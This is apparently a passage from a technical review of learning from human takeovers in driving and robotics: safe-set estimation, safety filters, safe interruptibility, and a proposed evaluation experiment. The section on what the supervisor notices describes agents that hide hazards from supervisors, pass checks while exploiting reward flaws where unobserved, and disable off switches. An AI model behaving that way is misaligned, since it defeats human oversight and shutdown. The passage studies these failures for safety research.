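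For a policy trained on the real car, Kelly and colleagues also divided the road area into small cells and checked whether high doubt coincided with parked cars and off-road ground. Across 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible value on every measure they tried. A somewhat higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a somewhat lower one marked safe areas as dangerous. This is encouraging because the software set the threshold without a map of dangerous places.

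Still, doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is. Kelly and colleagues expect the two to be linked because human drivers avoid risky places, so few recordings come from those places. That link should weaken during training, since every recovery adds data from near the limit of safety. Doubt could be high on a harmless stretch of road with unusual markings and very low at a dangerous junction that appears in hundreds of recordings.

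The threshold also never controlled the car. Kelly and colleagues suggest using it to hand over to a more cautious controller, but leave that to future work. Their results therefore support the claim that the threshold can warn of danger, but provide less evidence about recovery. Many runs that started outside the set went badly, and the experiment didn't show which cars could still have been saved.

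### With and without the supervisor

Li and colleagues counted safety violations (collisions with other vehicles or obstacles) both while a person guarded the learner and afterward.

| Driver | Violations in all of guarded training | Violations per unguarded test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30.14 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 38.35 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 77.38 | 3.39 | 64% |
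| Human | – | 0.16 | 98% |

At 0.79 violations per episode, HACO's finished policy would collect as many violations in about 38 episodes without a supervisor as it did in all of training, which it began with no driving skill. HG-DAgger's policy would take 16 episodes and IWR's 23. The supervisor evidently prevented many collisions that the finished policies could not prevent by themselves. Despite its 83% success rate, HACO's policy had a poor safety record, with about five times as many violations per episode as the human driver.

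A policy that doesn't get far has less time to hit anything, so counting violations per episode makes it look safer than it is. The simulator gives reward mostly for progress along the route, so dividing violations by reward roughly corrects for this. Per 100 points of reward, the human had 0.04 violations, HACO 0.23, IWR 1.1 and HG-DAgger 2.1. HG-DAgger is the least safe of the four on this measure, although it and IWR each had only one training run.

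The policies were tested without a guardian and on roads they hadn't seen in training, so some of the violations may come from the new roads. Li and colleagues also didn't deliberately start cars near the edge. Measuring how much the policies depended on their guardian would require running them unguarded on the training roads as well.

Li and colleagues prove that the guardian limits how unsafe training can be, but this limit doesn't apply when the policy drives alone.

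### Failures that never reach the data

If the supervisor always takes over in time, the recordings contain no failures, so any method that tries to learn the limits of safe states has to extrapolate what happens beyond the point of takeover.

Suppose the supervisor takes over whenever the car is 80 centimetres from the middle of its lane, and a ditch begins at 150. The data contain many examples at 80 centimetres, all of which end well because a person steered the car back, but none at 140. A neural network critic still assigns a value to that position, and because the data include no examples of the ditch, it may well be much the same as the value of the rescued positions nearby.

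An emergency stop has the same effect because it ends the run. Pronovost and colleagues still count future value after a stop, but that value has to come from other runs that passed nearby.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes an error made by a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will see after a series of actions. The model's training data included little or nothing about entering a certain failure region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, it showed the robot jumping out of it to somewhere safe. A planner that relied on this prediction would rate the route as safe.

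Simply recording more crashes may not solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm with a penalty for crashes had about 2,770 violations in training, then averaged 0.73 per test episode. HACO did almost as well in testing after only 30 violations in training. The conventional algorithm's figure varied a lot between runs, and the two methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that crashes are useless as data. In any case, HACO couldn't learn much from its 30 violations, because it had no access to the simulator's record of collisions.

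Late takeovers put some failures into the data, but they also allow real crashes. Another option is to treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe, as some of the methods reviewed in *Discriminative Barrier Functions* do. This keeps a robot from relying on extrapolation, but it also rules out harmless states that nobody visited.

### Learning the safe set itself

A designer can estimate the set of safe states explicitly instead of relying on the policy to learn its limits. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) do this with emergency stops in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*. Their support set $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ contains the states in which the learner may continue, and leaving it ends the episode with no further reward. A supervisor can define the set implicitly by pressing the stop button, or software can build it from recordings of an expert by removing the states that the expert rarely visits.

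Removing states can make the best solution unavailable, and Ainsworth and colleagues bound that loss. If an episode has $H$ steps with at most one unit of reward each, and $h(s)$ is the probability that the expert visits state $s$ at some point in an episode, then

$$J(\pi_e)-J(\hat\pi^*)\leq H\sum_{s\notin\hat{\mathcal{S}}}h(s).$$

Here $J$ is total expected reward, $\pi_e$ is the expert and $\hat\pi^*$ is the best policy under the stops. With 100 steps and removed states whose probabilities add up to 0.01, $\hat\pi^*$ falls short of the expert by at most one unit out of 100. If the expert never visits the removed states, $\hat\pi^*$ does at least as well as the expert.

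They tested this on a slippery grid with holes, putting emergency stops in the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit. Learning became much faster, and final performance fell only slightly. Ten expert runs were enough to build a very good set of stop states. On a simulated pendulum and the running robot Half Cheetah, stops triggered by simple upper and lower limits on each measurement also made training faster and more reliable. Without stops, many Half Cheetah policies learned to flip the robot onto its back and scoot it along.

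These experiments measured reward and learning speed but not danger. The set contains the states an expert visits, so a safe detour can lie outside it. The policy also gets no practice outside the set, so it will probably recover poorly if it leaves the set once the stops are gone. A robot that never leaves its starting position also stays in the set, because the expert started there too. Ainsworth and colleagues point out this problem and propose sets that change over time, or limits on how often the robot may visit a state.

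*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) also relies on a supervisor who only ends a run when it becomes unsafe. It compares new states with the recorded ones by a nearest-neighbour rule and uses conformal prediction to guarantee how much of the unsafe set its estimate covers. For example, if 19 unsafe states each have a score and a twentieth comes from the same source, the chance that the twentieth scores higher than all the others is at most 1 in 20. A boundary at the highest recorded score therefore catches a new unsafe state at least 95% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

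This kind of guarantee suits a warning signal, but it depends on new states coming from the same distribution as the old ones, and retraining the policy changes which states it reaches. The guarantee also covers only states like those in which a person stopped the robot, so it doesn't cover dangers the person never recognised.

A single stop carries little information about other runs, as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows formally. Suppose a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from people, determines how good a run is. If a person stops run $\xi$ at step $t$, the weights $w$ must satisfy

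$$w^\top\bigl(\Phi(\xi^{0:t})-\Phi(\xi)\bigr)\geq 0,$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features and $\xi^{0:t}$ is the part of the run before the stop. In other words, stopping there was at least as good as carrying on. The constraint compares the run only with a shorter version of itself. Comparisons between different runs rule out strictly more of the possible weights, so a designer who has only emergency stops needs more of them, or stronger assumptions, to locate the edge.

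Corrections with a direction can be more informative. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use them to learn a constraint for a robot that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. A planned movement $\xi$ counts as safe if

$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\leq 0,$$

where the designer chooses the features $\phi_i$ and the robot learns the weights $\theta_i$. The person only has to indicate a direction, such as left or right, and not how far to go. Each correction rules out some of the possible weights. If every correction ruled out half of what remained, 20 of them would leave about a millionth.

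Xie and colleagues prove that learning either succeeds within a limited number of corrections or reveals that no weights fit. The second outcome is valuable because few methods can detect when they cannot represent the supervisor's limit of safe states. Xie and colleagues tested the method with people in two simulation games and on a real robot arm that poured water while moving, and tens of corrections were enough.

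Xie and colleagues' method assumes that people correct the robot while it is still in the safe zone, because correcting a car after a crash, for example, is futile. It also treats everything before an emergency stop as safe. EIL assumes almost the opposite, since it labels the last steps before a takeover as bad. If a supervisor reacts slowly, Xie and colleagues' method could treat some unsafe states as safe. It also learns the user's own idea of safety, which may differ between users, so even a perfectly learned limit may not match real danger.

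### When failure is already unavoidable

A car at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 10 metres away and has no room to steer, a crash is unavoidable even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. Any useful limit of safe states has to come before the point where a crash becomes unavoidable.

A latent safety filter is a method for finding such an edge. It works on a compressed version of the robot's observations and has a backup policy that steers away from failure. *AnySafe* (2025) describes its central part, the safety value function, as a measure of how close the robot is to inevitable failure. Let $\ell(s)$ be positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failures. In its simplest form, the safety value satisfies

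$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V(s')\Bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The minimum records the worst moment on the way, and the maximum assumes the best possible driving from now on. For the car near the wall, $\ell$ could be the remaining 10 metres, but $V$ is zero or less because even full braking ends in a collision. The critics in takeover methods usually estimate something else, namely how often the supervisor will step in or how much reward will follow.

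The gap between "not yet failed" and "can't be saved" grows with speed. At the 4–5 m/s of Kelly and colleagues' simulated starts, the same brakes stop a car within about 1.6 metres. When they compared doubt with a map of obstacles, they left out the strip of road from which a collision is unavoidable, as they acknowledge in a footnote. This omission hardly matters at low speed, but it would on a motorway.

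Takeovers might in principle help locate this earlier edge, since a competent supervisor acts while rescue is still possible. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) concerns a similar effect in constraints learned from data. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the system can't avoid failure. If a learned constraint is such a tube, it is specific to a particular machine and its conditions, and it becomes inaccurate when worn brakes or a wet road move the true edge.

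Filters have worked on real robots. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a person steering a robot arm by remote control spilled sweets from an open bag by lifting its closed end too quickly. With the filter running, the safety value fell below its threshold during the same movement, and the backup policy overrode the person before the sweets came out. But the researchers had trained the failure classifier on observations they had labelled by hand as violations. Spilling sweets does little harm, but a supervisor who prevents every failure leaves no such examples to label.

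More labels don't help if safe and unsafe states look the same in the robot's observations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) considers filters that group states into cells and make one decision per cell. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe transitions, the filter must either accept the unsafe ones or refuse the safe ones. The paper proves that a filter that accepts no unsafe transition in the data must refuse at least the share of safe transitions that fall in these mixed cells. For example, if 80 out of 1,000 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter must refuse at least 8% of the safe transitions. Supervisors who react to things outside the learner's camera view create the same problem, because identical images then carry different labels.

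### Danger, or what the supervisor notices

Training a policy only to avoid takeovers doesn't directly train it to avoid danger. The penalty depends on the supervisor's reaction, so a hazard that the supervisor never notices adds no penalty. A robot arm might learn to block the supervisor's view of a hazard with its elbow, because this would reduce the penalty as much as avoiding the hazard. As the geometry of takeover avoidance shows, policies that trigger equally few takeovers receive the same penalty.

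Research on safe interruptibility starts from the opposite concern, that interruptions will change what an agent learns to seek. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study how to prevent this. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the outdoor job earns only 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside and sort, even though the person intervened only to protect it from the rain.

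Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of as part of the task. The agent should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, and so neither prevent interruptions nor seek them. Whether it does so depends on which next action the critic's target uses. Of two standard algorithms, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including forced ones. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, but becomes so if its target uses the action its own policy would have chosen. Just before a takeover, HIL-SERL's critic follows much the same rule as this modified Sarsa, although the proofs don't cover neural networks trained on small amounts of data.

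Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function, so an interruption should teach the agent nothing about its goal. RLIF has no such function and uses takeovers as the reward signal instead. Once a takeover carries a penalty of −1, even Q-learning will learn to avoid it, because it ignores whether an action was forced but still learns from the reward. The learners that provoked takeovers in driving experiments had the opposite problem, because they gained from being rescued.

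Safe interruptibility doesn't solve the missing-data problem either. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions can't be completely reliable during learning, although their reliability may approach 100% over time. For example, an agent at the edge of a cliff must sometimes go over it. If the supervisor prevents every fall, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may never learn that the cliff is dangerous.

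Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis and tested whether an agent would learn to deceive its supervisor. Their agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the agent has to abort the real task and receives a penalty of 3.

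Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in the simulation, so the supervisor caught it every time. Ordinary Sarsa went to the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. An evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, earning the most reward and passing every check. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer Q-learning's failure, because it makes the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor.

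Ignoring interruptions has a drawback. In another of their tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The Q-learning agent left its off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategy agents avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. These tests in tiny artificial worlds don't show how often a robot would learn to hide a hazard, but they do show that an agent can have a clean record under supervision and still behave badly wherever the supervisor isn't checking.

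### An experiment that would separate the claims

A simulator is the right place for this experiment because it can put a car in a dangerous state thousands of times without hurting anyone. Human supervisors would train a policy through takeovers, and the researchers would then freeze the policy and remove the supervisors.

The researchers would also need to compare the policy's limit with the point where the supervisors would take over and the point where failure becomes physically unavoidable. To find the first, they could show the same supervisors short clips that begin in the test states and ask them when they would take over. To find the second, they could have a planner with full knowledge of the simulator search from each state for a sequence of actions that avoids failure. If the search finds none, that wouldn't prove failure is unavoidable, but with a strong planner it would come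 close.

| Claim | Where the car starts | What to measure | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays inside | ordinary positions, on training roads and new ones | departures from the supervisors' permitted set per km | frequent departures on the training roads |
| It recovers | from mid-lane to beyond the edge, at various speeds and headings, wherever the planner found an escape | share of starts that return to the set | failures from positions that the planner could escape |
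| It warns | the same positions, plus harmless but unfamiliar scenes | alarms before departures, and false alarms | alarms that follow unfamiliarity instead of risk |
| Its edge matches danger | both sides of the physical edge | distance between the learned edge and the physical one | an edge that moves with what supervisors can see |

The researchers could test whether the learned limit depends on what supervisors can see by varying the visibility of one hazard. Suppose the simulator counts overheated brakes as a failure, although the car keeps driving normally. The learner receives the brake temperature in every training run, but only half of the supervisors see it on a gauge. If the policies trained with the two groups treat hot brakes differently, they have learned what their supervisors noticed.

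Training two more policies would help explain the results. The first would imitate demonstrations that took the same amount of human time as the takeovers, to show what the takeovers added. The second would learn from the same takeovers plus simulated continuations in which nobody intervened and the car crashed. If only the second policy learned the limits of safe states correctly, the other policies' errors would probably be due to the lack of crashes in their training data.

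The positions should be grouped by distance from the edge, so that good results in the middle of the road can't hide bad ones near the edge. As with the clean runs discussed earlier, each group would need about 300 starts without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%. The procedure would also need several supervisors, since one person's habits could otherwise be mistaken for a property of the method.
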